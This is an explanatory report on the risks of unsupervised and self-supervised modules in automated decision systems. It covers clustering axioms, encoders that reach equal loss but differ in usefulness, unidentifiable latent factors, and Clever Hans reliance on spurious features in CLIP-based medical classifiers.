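# Risks of using unsupervised machine learning modules in automated decision systems

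## What unsupervised modules are and where decision systems use them

An automated decision system takes data about a case and returns a decision, or a recommendation for a person to act on, such as paying an insurance claim, auditing a tax return, or pulling a part off the production line. The data usually passes through a series of components, which together form the decision pipeline. Some of these components are modules that a machine-learning algorithm has fitted to data.

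An unsupervised module learns from data without labels, so its training examples don't include the correct output. Some of these modules sort customers into groups. Others score how unusual a payment looks or condense a medical scan into a list of numbers. A later component in the pipeline then uses the group, score or list to make a decision.

Developers mostly do without labels because they have too few of them. Groll, Khanna and Zeldin (2024), in *A Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection Framework in Life Insurance Contracts*, describe labelling anomalous contracts as laborious, costly and often impossible given how much data life insurers hold. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) describes two further difficulties with fraud. Insurers never investigate most claims, so they never learn which of them were false, and fraudsters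 change tactics, so existing labels become outdated. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also moved away from labels when it began training models on current tax returns instead of on the results of past examinations, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury watchdog that oversees the agency.

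### What each kind of training rewards

In supervised learning, every training input xᵢ comes with a label yᵢ, and the algorithm adjusts a function f to make the total error Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) small, where ℓ measures how far an output is from its label. TIGTA's example is a model that predicts the length of a commute from the time of day and the weather, after training on commutes of known length. Labels can be wrong or biased, but they specify what the function should predict. The developer can also hold back some labeled examples and measure the same error on them.

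Without labels, a module's training objective can depend only on the inputs. The k-means algorithm, a standard clustering method, places k centres c₁, …, cₖ to minimise Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖², the summed squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre, which favours tight groups. A density model p, which assigns each input a probability density, usually learns by maximising Σᵢ log p(xᵢ), which favours high density where training data is plentiful. Neither objective measures whether an input involves fraud, cancer or cracked glass.

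Self-supervised learning creates a training task from the data itself. One version hides part of each example and trains the model to guess it, by minimising −log p(hidden part | visible part). Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, trained a model this way for the digital bank Revolut, on 24 billion events from the records of 26 million users. The model had to restore single tokens (the small units into which it splits its data), which were hidden with a probability of 15%, whole events, hidden with 10%, and all values of a given field, such as the currency, hidden with 10%. Every gap has a right answer, as in supervised learning, but here the data supplies it. The bank wants the representation, or embedding, which is the list of numbers the model computes on the way to its guess. It doesn't need the guess itself, because it already knows the hidden values, such as the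 currency of its customers' payments.

The other common version is contrastive. The algorithm makes two altered copies of one example, computes their representations z and z⁺, and minimises

−log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ) ],

where s measures similarity, the sum runs over z⁺ and the representations of other examples, and the constant τ sets how heavily the closest of those others weigh. Two copies of one transaction should land close together and everything else far off. Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu (2026), in *CARTA*, a project of researchers at Visa and MIT, used a loss of this type to train an encoder for payment transactions.

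Some writers treat self-supervised learning as a separate category. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) counts self-supervised models as unsupervised. This grouping is more useful for questions of risk, because neither kind of model is trained on data that specifies the output the pipeline needs.

### Four kinds of module

Let x be the input to the pipeline, φ(x) the module's output and g the downstream rule, so the decision is g(φ(x)). The module φ may return a group number, a single score or several hundred coordinates. The rule g may be a cut-off, a table of prices or another trained model.

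In clustering, φ(x) is the number of the group to which x belongs. In k-means, where the analyst sets k, this is the index of the nearest centre. Companies use clustering to form customer or risk segments, and g then assigns each segment a treatment, such as a premium, a credit offer or a closer look. Chandrahas and colleagues reuse their encoder, which reduces a payment to 16 numbers, for what they call exploratory risk stratification. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, held a competition to find suspicious billing in its claims data. CMS reports that many of the ten finalist teams concentrated on anomaly detection and clustering. These uses are closer to exploration than to automatic decision, but the step between them is short because any rule an employee writes can use a segment number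 stored in a database.

An anomaly detector scores how unusual x is compared with its training data, and g is normally a threshold. Groll and colleagues describe one of the simplest detectors, which averages the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours and flags x if the average exceeds a limit. That limit is computed from the mean and standard deviation of such distances across the dataset, so the whole detector, including g, can run without any confirmed anomalies.

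The IRS runs a more elaborate detector on corporate tax returns. Its Line Anomaly Recommender, in use since March 2021 for companies with assets between $10 million and $250 million, estimates what each line of a return should contain from its relationship to the other lines. It uses the gap between the estimate and the reported figure to calculate risk scores for each line and for the whole return. Human classifiers review the output without seeing the scores, and the returns they judge high-risk become available to examiners. TIGTA found that the responsible division had no specific data on the results of examining these returns, so it was unclear whether the scores identify non-compliance.

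Anomaly detection suits factory inspection because defects are rare and take many forms. Kauffmann and colleagues used MVTec-AD, a public set of product images in 15 categories whose training images show only products without defects. One of their detectors compares a new image pixel by pixel with each training image, then scores it by a soft minimum (a smoothed version of the smallest value) of the squared distances. Images that score above a threshold are classified as defective.

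A density model returns p(x) or its logarithm, and a low value marks the input as atypical. Density models overlap with anomaly detectors. For example, a kernel density estimate is the sum of small Gaussian bumps, one centred on each training image. Its negative logarithm is, up to constants, a soft minimum of squared distances to those images, which is the same as the factory score above. Density models differ mostly in how they are used. A density model can check inputs before they enter the pipeline. If log p(x) falls below a limit, g withholds x and requests a new scan, a corrected form or a human reader. Kauffmann and colleagues list such quality and integrity checks among the basic uses of unsupervised detectors. *A Semi-Supervised Approach to Anomaly Detection for Tax Compliance* cites 2018 work by Parker, Gewurz and Roberts, who used Gaussian mixture models to test the quality and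 validity of sparsely filled tax forms. These models build a density from a limited number of bell-shaped components.

An encoder maps x to a representation, a list of numbers used in place of the raw data. Encoders are the most widely usable of the four modules, because almost any rule can take a list of numbers as input.

### One encoder, many rules

ArteraAI Breast, software that estimates the risk that an early breast cancer will spread, combines an unlabelled φ with a labelled g. The US regulator, FDA, describes it in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The inputs are a scanned slide of tumour tissue and the patient's age, tumour size and lymph-node status. Self-supervised learning supplied the features that the software extracts from the slide. The development data recorded 997 cases of spread to distant organs, so the risk score built on those features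 could be trained on outcomes. FDA states explicitly that the developers trained the company's earlier prostate model on metastases and cancer deaths among the patients. A single cut-off turns the breast score into "High" or "Low", and a physician weighs the result with other evidence. The developers chose the cut-off partly to leave enough patients in each group for later validation, so g includes design choices that are separate from what φ learned.

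The same φ can serve more than one g. Ostroukhov and colleagues froze their encoder, meaning they stopped changing it, and trained simple linear models on its output for tasks that included credit scoring, fraud detection and predicting whether a customer will open a message. Fitting such a model typically takes a couple of minutes. When they lightly trained the encoder further for each task, its largest version beat Revolut's existing task-specific models on all six tasks in the main comparison. Measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how well a score picks out rare cases, credit scoring improved by 130% but the prediction of a customer's lifetime value improved by less than 2%. Revolut publishes only relative figures from offline tests, so the actual error rates are unknown.

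A module shared by several systems may not suit all of them. When Ostroukhov and colleagues replaced their own method for handling transaction descriptions with a ready-made text encoder, credit scoring improved by another 16% on the same measure, but product recommendation got 6% worse on its own measure.

Chandrahas and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the approach, but they also show a limit. On one fraud benchmark, a linear model trained on their frozen representation with 1% of the labels beat one trained on the raw features with all of the labels. On a second dataset, a fully supervised model outperformed every model built on the representation.

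For text and images, many teams use a pretrained encoder φ instead of training their own. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) noted in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* that developers increasingly build on pretrained models such as BERT, a text encoder that learned by filling in masked words. They get better performance but give up control over the training data. The same tradeoff exists in medicine, where a diagnostic classifier may use an encoder that somebody else trained on a large collection of scans.

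### An invented insurer

In this invented example, an insurer screens 100,000 claims a month, of which 1,000 (1%) are fraudulent. An encoder e, trained without labels on past claims, turns each claim x into a representation e(x). An anomaly detector s then computes the average distance from e(x) to its nearest neighbours among last year's claims. Together, the two modules give each claim a score φ(x) = s(e(x)). The rule g sends a claim to an investigator if φ(x) exceeds a threshold t, and pays it automatically otherwise. The investigators can open 3,000 files a month, so at launch the insurer sets t to flag the 3% of claims with the highest scores. Of those 3,000 claims, 800 turn out to be fraudulent.

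| Claims in the first month (invented) | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to an investigator | 800 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| Paid automatically | 200 | 96,800 | 97,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The detector misses 200 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims, a false negative rate of 20%. It flags 2,200 of the 99,000 honest ones, a false positive rate of about 2.2%. Even at that low rate, nearly three quarters of the flagged claims are honest, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. The score measures distance from other claims, which is only loosely related to dishonesty. Some odd claims are genuine, and *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* points out that some fraud looks ordinary.

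The insurer sees only the top row of the table in full. Its investigators can establish that 800 of the flagged claims were false, but nobody opens the other 97,000, so the company has no direct way to learn that 200 of those were false too. Real payers are in a similar position. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, Medicare pays more than a billion claims a year, and reviewers generally check medical records before payment for fewer than 1% of them. The agency that runs Medicare looks for anomalous patterns in the rest, such as sudden spikes in billing, and uses them to open investigations and to help decide when to suspend payments to a provider.

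The invented insurer also feeds its encoder's representation e(x) into a supervised model that predicts what each claim will cost. The finance department uses that prediction to set its reserves.

### Where the boundary is soft

Large language models are the most familiar mixed case. They first learn to predict the next token in a vast body of text, which is self-supervised learning. Developers then have people rate or compare the model's answers, or have a program check whether they are correct, and train the model further towards answers that score well. A language model that reads claim letters for an insurer is therefore not purely unsupervised. It may still share the central weakness of unsupervised modules, because the people who rated its answers were probably not judging whether it had understood that insurer's claims.

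Revolut's encoder also becomes partly supervised, though to a lesser degree. The light further training used labelled data for each task and changed 2–4% of the encoder's weights. The tuned versions beat the frozen one every time. For the largest model, the gain on the precision–recall measure was 10% in credit scoring and 54% in predicting which customers would open a message. The drawback is that tuning replaces the single shared φ with several slightly different ones.

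Labels also affect modules that never train on them. Someone had to check that the MVTec-AD training images show no defects, which amounts to labelling each one "normal". The IRS tested its Line Anomaly Recommender against past examination results before putting it into service, so labels informed the decision to adopt the model but not what it learned. For individual tax returns, the agency reverses the usual order of supervised and unsupervised learning. A supervised scoring formula that dates from 1969 ranks the returns for possible examination. An unsupervised model then suggests the three issues on each selected return that most deserve a look, though the examiner may ignore all of them.

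## Why unlabelled data does not settle what a module should learn

An unsupervised training score measures how well a module fits its inputs. Researchers have proved that very different clusterings, encoders and models of hidden factors can fit the same unlabelled data equally well. A good score is therefore not evidence that a module suits a decision, because another module with the same score may behave differently. Which one the pipeline gets depends on the developer's choices and sometimes on the random numbers used in training.

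### Three demands on a clustering method

The invented insurer could group its claims by size, by type of injury or by region, and the claims carry no label that makes one grouping correct. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked what a clustering method ought to do regardless of its algorithm. In this setting a method f receives n points and a distance d(i, j) between every two of them. It returns a partition, which puts each point in exactly one group. Kleinberg considered three properties:

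- Scale invariance: f(αd) = f(d) for every α > 0, so measuring the distances in other units doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: for every partition of the points, some set of distances makes f return it.
- Consistency: if f returns a partition Γ, it still returns Γ after distances within the groups of Γ shrink and distances between them grow.

No clustering method has all three properties. With two points, for example, there is only one distance, and rescaling can turn it into any other. A scale-invariant method therefore always returns the same partition, whereas richness requires that it be able to return either one.

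With more points, the proof also uses consistency. Suppose a scale-invariant and consistent method sometimes returns a coarse partition Γ₁ and sometimes a finer one Γ₀ that splits the groups of Γ₁. Consistency implies that there are limits a₀ < b₀ such that the method returns Γ₀ whenever distances within the groups of Γ₀ are at most a₀ and distances between them are at least b₀. The same holds for Γ₁ with limits a₁ < b₁.

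We can choose distances so that the groups of Γ₀ are extremely tight, those within the same group of Γ₁ are a moderate distance apart, at most a₁, and all others are at least b₁ apart. The method must then return Γ₁. We can also multiply all distances by a constant that lifts the moderate ones above b₀ but leaves the tiny ones below a₀. The method must now return Γ₀, although scale invariance requires the same result as before. A scale-invariant and consistent method can therefore never return both a partition and a finer version of it, as richness requires it to be able to do.

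Kleinberg used single linkage to show that any two of the properties are compatible. This method starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose nearest members are closest. The analyst decides when it stops. As an invented example, suppose claim A is for $1,000, B for $2,000, C for $7,000 and D for $9,000. The distance between two claims is the difference between their amounts in thousands of dollars.

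| Stopping rule | Resulting groups | Property the rule lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at two groups | A, B / C, D | Richness |
| Link only claims at most 1.5 apart | A, B / C / D | Scale invariance |
| Link only claims at most 70% of the largest distance apart | A, B, C, D | Consistency |

The first rule can never return three groups. Under the second, an analyst who records the amounts in hundreds of dollars but leaves the limit at 1.5 gets four groups of one claim each. Under the third, the single group can split even though no two claims have moved further apart. If A rises to $1,900 and D falls to $7,100, the largest distance drops from 8 to 5.2, so the limit drops from 5.6 to 3.64. The gap of 5 between B and C now exceeds the limit, and the group splits in two.

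The popular k-means algorithm lacks two of the properties, richness and consistency. It isn't rich because the analyst fixes the number of clusters, k. Kleinberg proved that a version whose centres are data points isn't consistent when there are enough points. His counterexample has a large loose group and a small tight one. With k = 2, k-means finds both groups. But if each half of the large group tightens, the best centres move to the two halves, and the small group has to join one of them. An insurer that prices by segment could therefore change some customers' premiums because other customers had become more alike.

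### What the replies leave open

Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argued that the contradiction comes mostly from how Kleinberg set up the problem. They objected to his consistency requirement because pulling the members of each group together should raise confidence in that grouping, but can raise confidence in a rival grouping even more. In their example, such a change turns data with six clear clusters into data that three clusters describe better.

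They therefore applied the axioms to measures of a partition's quality. For a measure, consistency requires only that the change doesn't worsen the partition's score, even if another partition then scores better. All three axioms are then compatible. The proof uses a measure called relative margin, which is calculated using one representative from each group. Every other point's distance to its nearest representative is divided by its distance to the second nearest, and these ratios are averaged. The score is the lowest average over all choices of representatives, and lower is better.

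This is a good answer to anyone who reads the theorem as proof that clustering is incoherent, but it doesn't settle which groups the insurer should use. Ackerman and Ben-David offer a second measure, weakest link, that also satisfies the axioms. It divides the longest step needed to chain together the members of any one group by the shortest distance between groups. For the four claims, three groups score better than two on relative margin (0.167 against 0.225), but two score better than three on weakest link (0.4 against 0.5). Ackerman and Ben-David concede that there is no definition of clustering against which to check a set of axioms. They had to add a fourth axiom because the first three allow measures whose result depends on the identity of particular data points.

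Other repairs need more input from the analyst. In 2009, Zadeh and Ben-David had the analyst supply the number of clusters and required richness only among partitions with that many clusters. According to *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024), if two further axioms are added, single linkage is the only method that satisfies them all. This result depends on accepting all the axioms, and the analyst still has to supply the number of clusters.

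In the most recent reply, *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) change the output to a hierarchy of nested groups, so that new subgroups can appear inside an old group without replacing it. Close analogues of the three properties are then compatible, even with the added requirement that the order of the points not matter. Uncountably many methods satisfy all these conditions, and many of these methods are mutually incompatible, although they all report clusters that are sufficiently well separated from the rest of the data.

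A pricing table usually needs each customer in exactly one segment, so somebody has to cut the hierarchy into a flat partition. Kuroda and colleagues point out that the original theorem applies to every rule for making that cut.

### Whether the groups are real

Clustering can suggest candidates for what philosophers call natural kinds, which are divisions in the world, such as the chemical elements, that support predictions about new members. The agreement on well-separated clusters gives some reason to take those clusters seriously. But k-means returns k groups even from data spread evenly over a square, so getting groups from an algorithm does not show that they exist in the world. The groups also depend on the features and the distance measure that the analyst chose.

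Several groupings of the same data can be right at once. Grouping insurance claims by injury helps a medical reviewer, and grouping them by repair shop helps a fraud investigator. Checking whether the groups predict something the algorithm never used is more useful than asking which grouping is the true one. Cancer researchers, for instance, cluster tumours by gene activity and then compare how long the patients in each cluster survive.

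Repeating the clustering on random subsamples is a weaker check. It exposes groups that depend on a few data points, but a grouping can be stable and still useless for the decision. For example, the insurer's claims might fall into the same clusters every time because its branch offices enter them in different software.

### Encoders with equal scores

Encoders have this problem too, even though they don't have to divide anything into groups. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, a study of the contrastive loss, which compares altered copies of the inputs.

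In the paper's simplest example, an input is a string of values, each +1 or −1, and the correct label depends only on the first few. The altered copies keep those few values and shrink the rest by a random factor, which should teach the encoder to ignore the irrelevant values. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses the encoder's representation as input.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss (lower is better) | Accuracy |
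|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand, useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed by hand, useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same network, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The first two encoders have the same loss, but one allows perfect classification and the other allows classification no better than random guessing. Among the three trained encoders, the one with the highest loss has the best accuracy.

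The useless encoder exists because shrinking a value doesn't change its sign, so the original input can be worked out from any of its copies. An encoder can therefore match up the copies of each input without placing inputs with the same label near each other. Saunshi and colleagues proved a general version for cases in which copies of different inputs never coincide. If the two classes are equally common and the representation is short compared with the number of inputs, then for any encoder, some way of shuffling its representations among the inputs gives a loss at least as low and leaves a linear classifier close to chance.

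Ordinary images nearly meet the condition on copies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, a classifier could tell which of 5,000 pictures of the same class an altered copy came from, with over 99.5% accuracy. *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives an even smaller example. A representation of two numbers is optimal for the contrastive loss but places the two classes at alternating corners, where no straight line can separate them.

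Useless encoders exist, but training does not necessarily produce one, and contrastive learning is successful in practice. Saunshi and colleagues compared three network architectures, which behaved much alike with the usual image alterations. The team then added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image, so that altered copies of different images could never be identical. A Vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than a ResNet, but a classifier using their representations did little better than chance, while the ResNet's representation remained useful.

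The encoder's usefulness thus came partly from inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to reach some solutions sooner than others. So if an engineer replaces the architecture and the training loss falls, the new encoder may still be worse for every decision that depends on it.

### Factors that unlabelled data cannot separate

Some developers want an encoder to produce a disentangled representation as well as good predictions. Each coordinate of such a representation corresponds to one underlying factor, such as an object's shape or colour, which would make a module much easier to inspect. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone can't provide such a representation.

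Suppose that two independent factors lie behind the insurer's claims, the severity of the injury z₁ and the claimant's age z₂. Each is scaled to follow a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

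The rotation preserves distance from the origin, since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. But each mixes severity and age equally. If some function h turns the original factors into the recorded claim, x = h(z₁, z₂), then another function can produce the same claim from u₁ and u₂ by rotating them back and applying h. Both accounts imply exactly the same distribution of claims, so more claims won't show which is correct.

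The same problem arises with any independent factors that have a density, not only Gaussian ones. Locatello and colleagues show this by converting each factor separately to a Gaussian, rotating the results together, and converting back. The new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each depends on all of the old ones. Infinitely many rotations do this, so there are infinitely many alternative sets of factors.

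The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data might have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. To test whether existing methods do this, the team trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors. The models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then rebuild the image from them. Each of the six methods tested added a different term to the training objective to encourage disentanglement. The team ran every method at six strengths of that term, with 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training).

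On average, the choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together accounted for 59%, and the random seed for the rest. Computing these scores requires knowing the true factors, and none of the label-free measures tested, such as the error in rebuilding the images, reliably identified the good models. Settings that did well on one data set helped little on another, where the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time on the same score and 54.9% on a different score.

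These were toy images, and the range of settings was fixed in advance. Some methods might therefore do better with more tuning, but a developer can't tune them well without labels.

### What side information restores

The theorem does not apply to the method in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019), which uses one additional observed variable for each data point, such as the time of observation or a rough class label. The method requires the factors to be independent of each other for any given value of this variable, and their distributions to change with it.

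The insurer could use the season. Suppose the variance of severity rises from 1 to 4 in winter and the variance of age stays at 1. Severity and age are still independent in winter, but the rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂ now have a correlation of 0.6. A model that requires independence within every season therefore rules out the rotation. For two factors, the theorem requires at least three seasons with sufficiently different variances. If the factors are Gaussian and only their averages shift, the rotation still fits as well as the original factors.

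In simulations with 40 time segments, the method recovered factors that had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three standard autoencoder methods failed. An older method, which learns by guessing which segment each data point came from, did nearly as well on the same data. On data designed to make that guess easy, it guessed accurately without separating the factors at all, so a good training score again accompanied a poor representation.

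Later work uses other kinds of structure. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) cites one approach that assumes only a few factors change much from one moment to the next, and another that assumes each factor directly influences only a few others.

These results show that the impossibility is easier to avoid than its name suggests, because many businesses already record dates and rough categories. However, Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the guarantee extends to discrete data after finding an error in the proof, which matters because insurance claims and tax returns contain many discrete fields. Even when the guarantee holds, the factors come back in an unknown order, and each may be stretched or squeezed along its own scale, so someone still has to work out which coordinate represents age.

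### Writing a requirement

Suppose the insurer's policy is that a claimant's age must not affect whether a claim goes to an investigator. If an auditor knew that the encoder's coordinates were z₁ and z₂, they could remove age by deleting z₂. If the coordinates are u₁ and u₂ instead, deleting either one discards half the information about severity, and the remaining coordinate still has a correlation with age of 0.71 in absolute value.

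Ordinary performance figures don't reveal this. A linear model can undo a rotation, so the insurer's cost predictions would be equally accurate with either pair of coordinates. Rotation also preserves distances, so the nearest-neighbour anomaly scores would be identical. But stretching a coordinate changes distances, so two encoders that both recover the true factors, in the sense of Khemakhem and colleagues, could send different claims to the investigators.

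To check the policy, the auditor has to connect the representation to the human concept of age. The claims alone don't supply that connection, but labelled examples can. The insurer probably has labelled examples for age, but there may be no records for a concept such as frailty or honesty.

Supervised learning is also underdetermined, because many different functions fit the same labelled examples, so labels don't remove the need for judgement. But each labelled example rules out every function that gets it wrong. With an unsupervised module, a useful version and a useless one can both score perfectly, even on unlimited data.

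The data therefore comes without a specification, meaning a statement of required behaviour precise enough to test, so somebody has to write one. Developers often write part of it without noticing. If the insurer trains its encoder contrastively, using altered copies of each claim with random postcodes, the training pushes the encoder to ignore postcode. This is a policy decision, but it may be recorded only in a training script.

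Sometimes the specification has to cover more than the encoder. The same representation also feeds the model that predicts what each claim will cost, and that model may well need information about age, because older claimants often take longer to recover. Removing all information about age from the encoder would satisfy the fraud policy but make the reserves less accurate. The requirement about age therefore has to apply to the whole route from the claim to the investigator, which includes the encoder, the anomaly detector and the threshold.

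## Encoders that rely on the wrong features

Many encoders fit the same unlabelled data equally well, so the features an encoder relies on depend heavily on its training objective. Some of those features may be irrelevant to the decision. When a model reaches a correct output by relying on an irrelevant feature, researchers call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to unintentional cues from his handler, such as changes in posture.

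Researchers had already studied the Clever Hans effect extensively in supervised models, for example in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Kauffmann and colleagues looked for it in unsupervised models, where it can do more damage because many classifiers may share one encoder.

### What cropping and captions reward

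SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method for images, makes two copies of each picture by cropping a random part, enlarging it, shifting its colours and blurring it. The contrastive loss trains the encoder to represent the two copies similarly and other pictures differently, so a feature lowers the loss most if it appears in both crops and is rare in other pictures.

Suppose a random crop of a photo includes the person in the middle 90% of the time and a logo in the corner 25% of the time. Two independent crops will then both include the person 81% of the time, but both include the logo only 6% of the time. As a result, training amplifies the person's features in the encoder's output and suppresses the logo's.

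Contrastive training can also suppress a clearly visible feature. With 1,000 other pictures and τ = 0.1, the contrastive loss is ln 1,001, or about 6.91, if all similarities are equal. If the person's features alone raise the similarity of the two copies to 1 and leave all the others at 0, the loss falls to about 0.04. Learning the species of fish the person is holding could then reduce the loss by at most another 0.04, so training does little to make the encoder learn it.

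In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a general problem with objectives that maximise how much one copy reveals about the other. These objectives are greedy, and a superficial pattern such as a watermark can satisfy them. Barlow Twins, another method in the experiments below, also trains on random crops. It differs from SimCLR mainly in how it stops the encoder from giving every picture the same representation.

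CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that each picture's representation is close to that of its caption. Printed words and faces help match pictures to captions, because captions often repeat the words or name the person. Kauffmann and colleagues offer this as the reason CLIP emphasises both. They attribute the emphasis on central human figures in SimCLR and Barlow Twins to cropping.

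### A COVID-19 classifier built on CLIP

PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to simulate the early pandemic, when COVID-19 scans were scarce. They combined 535 chest X-rays from a collection on GitHub, 342 of them positive, with 2,597 negative ones that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had gathered between 1992 and 2015. They trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations.

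In the 2024 preprint of the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, the classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative scans) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but on the GitHub scans its balanced accuracy was 75.2% and its false positive rate was 40%. That rate is based on ten errors in only 25 negative scans, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%. Even a rate of 23% would be a serious problem in a diagnostic tool.

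The classifier relied on text-like annotations in the scans. The NIH negatives share similar marks in the upper right corner, which the classifier used as evidence against COVID-19. The GitHub negatives have different marks, so the classifier often labeled them positive.

The reliance on the wrong features could also have come from the classifier's training data. All the positive scans came from GitHub and 94% of the negative ones from NIH, so a supervised model could have learned to tell the collections apart too, and the study includes no supervised baseline for this task. To show that the fault was already in PubMedCLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues had to examine the encoder without the classifier.

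### How BiLRP explains a similarity

They did this with BiLRP, a method that explains why an encoder gives two inputs similar representations. The similarity of inputs x and x′ is the dot product of their representations:

s = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′),

where Φₖ(x) is the k-th coordinate of the representation of x. BiLRP divides s among pairs of input features, one from each image. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network and divides each neuron's value among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. The calculation has four steps:

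1. Compute both representations.
2. For each coordinate k, use LRP to divide Φₖ(x) among the pixels of x, and Φₖ(x′) among the pixels of x′.
3. Multiply the share of each pixel i in x by the share of each pixel j in x′, and add up the products over all coordinates:

   Bᵢⱼ = Σₖ LRPᵢ(Φₖ(x)) · LRPⱼ(Φₖ(x′)).

4. Combine pixels into larger patches and draw lines between the pairs of patches with the largest values.

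Suppose an encoder computes Φ₁ = p + 3q and Φ₂ = p for each scan, where p is the strength of a lung pattern and q is the strength of a text mark. Two scans with p = q = 1 both have the representation (4, 1), so their similarity is 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17. The scans are similar mostly because both have text on them, which contributes 3 × 3 = 9 of the 17. The lung pattern they share contributes only 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the two pairings of text in one scan with the lung pattern in the other contribute 3 each.

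Kauffmann and colleagues found this pattern in PubMedCLIP. The model correctly represented pairs of COVID-positive scans as similar, but it did so because of annotations that appeared in both images. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP.

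BiLRP doesn't require labels or a record of where each scan came from, but somebody still has to look at the highlighted patches and recognise that they are medically irrelevant. This is easy with printed text and would be much harder with a faint tint across the whole image.

### Trucks with logos and fish with people

To see whether the problem extends beyond medicine, Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on general-purpose encoders to distinguish eight types of truck and, in a separate task, 16 types of fish. They used photos from ImageNet, where some pictures of garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner. The team added a similar logo to every truck photo in the test set. For the fish, they tested separately on photos with and without people, and reweighted the photos with people so that no species dominated.

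| Encoder (accuracy, %) | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck results fit the explanation based on training objectives well. The logo worsened results only for CLIP, which learned from captions. Trucks mistaken for garbage trucks made up 55.1% of CLIP's errors on these pictures, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. Results hardly changed for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which train on random crops that often leave out the corners.

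The fish results are less clear. BiLRP showed all three unsupervised encoders responding to the people rather than the fish, and Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on photos with people. More than 70% of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins on these photos fell into the six species that people most often pose with, compared with 55.4% for the supervised encoder. But on photos without people, the supervised encoder lost 4.3 points, slightly more than any of the others. Some of that loss may come from a different mix of species. The supervised encoder also had an advantage because it had trained on ImageNet's labels, which include these same trucks and fish.

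### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and every laboratory cuts, stains and scans its slices a little differently. Unlabelled slides contain nothing to show that these differences are irrelevant to the diagnosis. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public pathology encoders and could predict the medical centre from the representations more accurately than the tissue source or cancer type. Images of other cancers from the same centre caused the errors that classifiers built on the encoders made in identifying cancer types.

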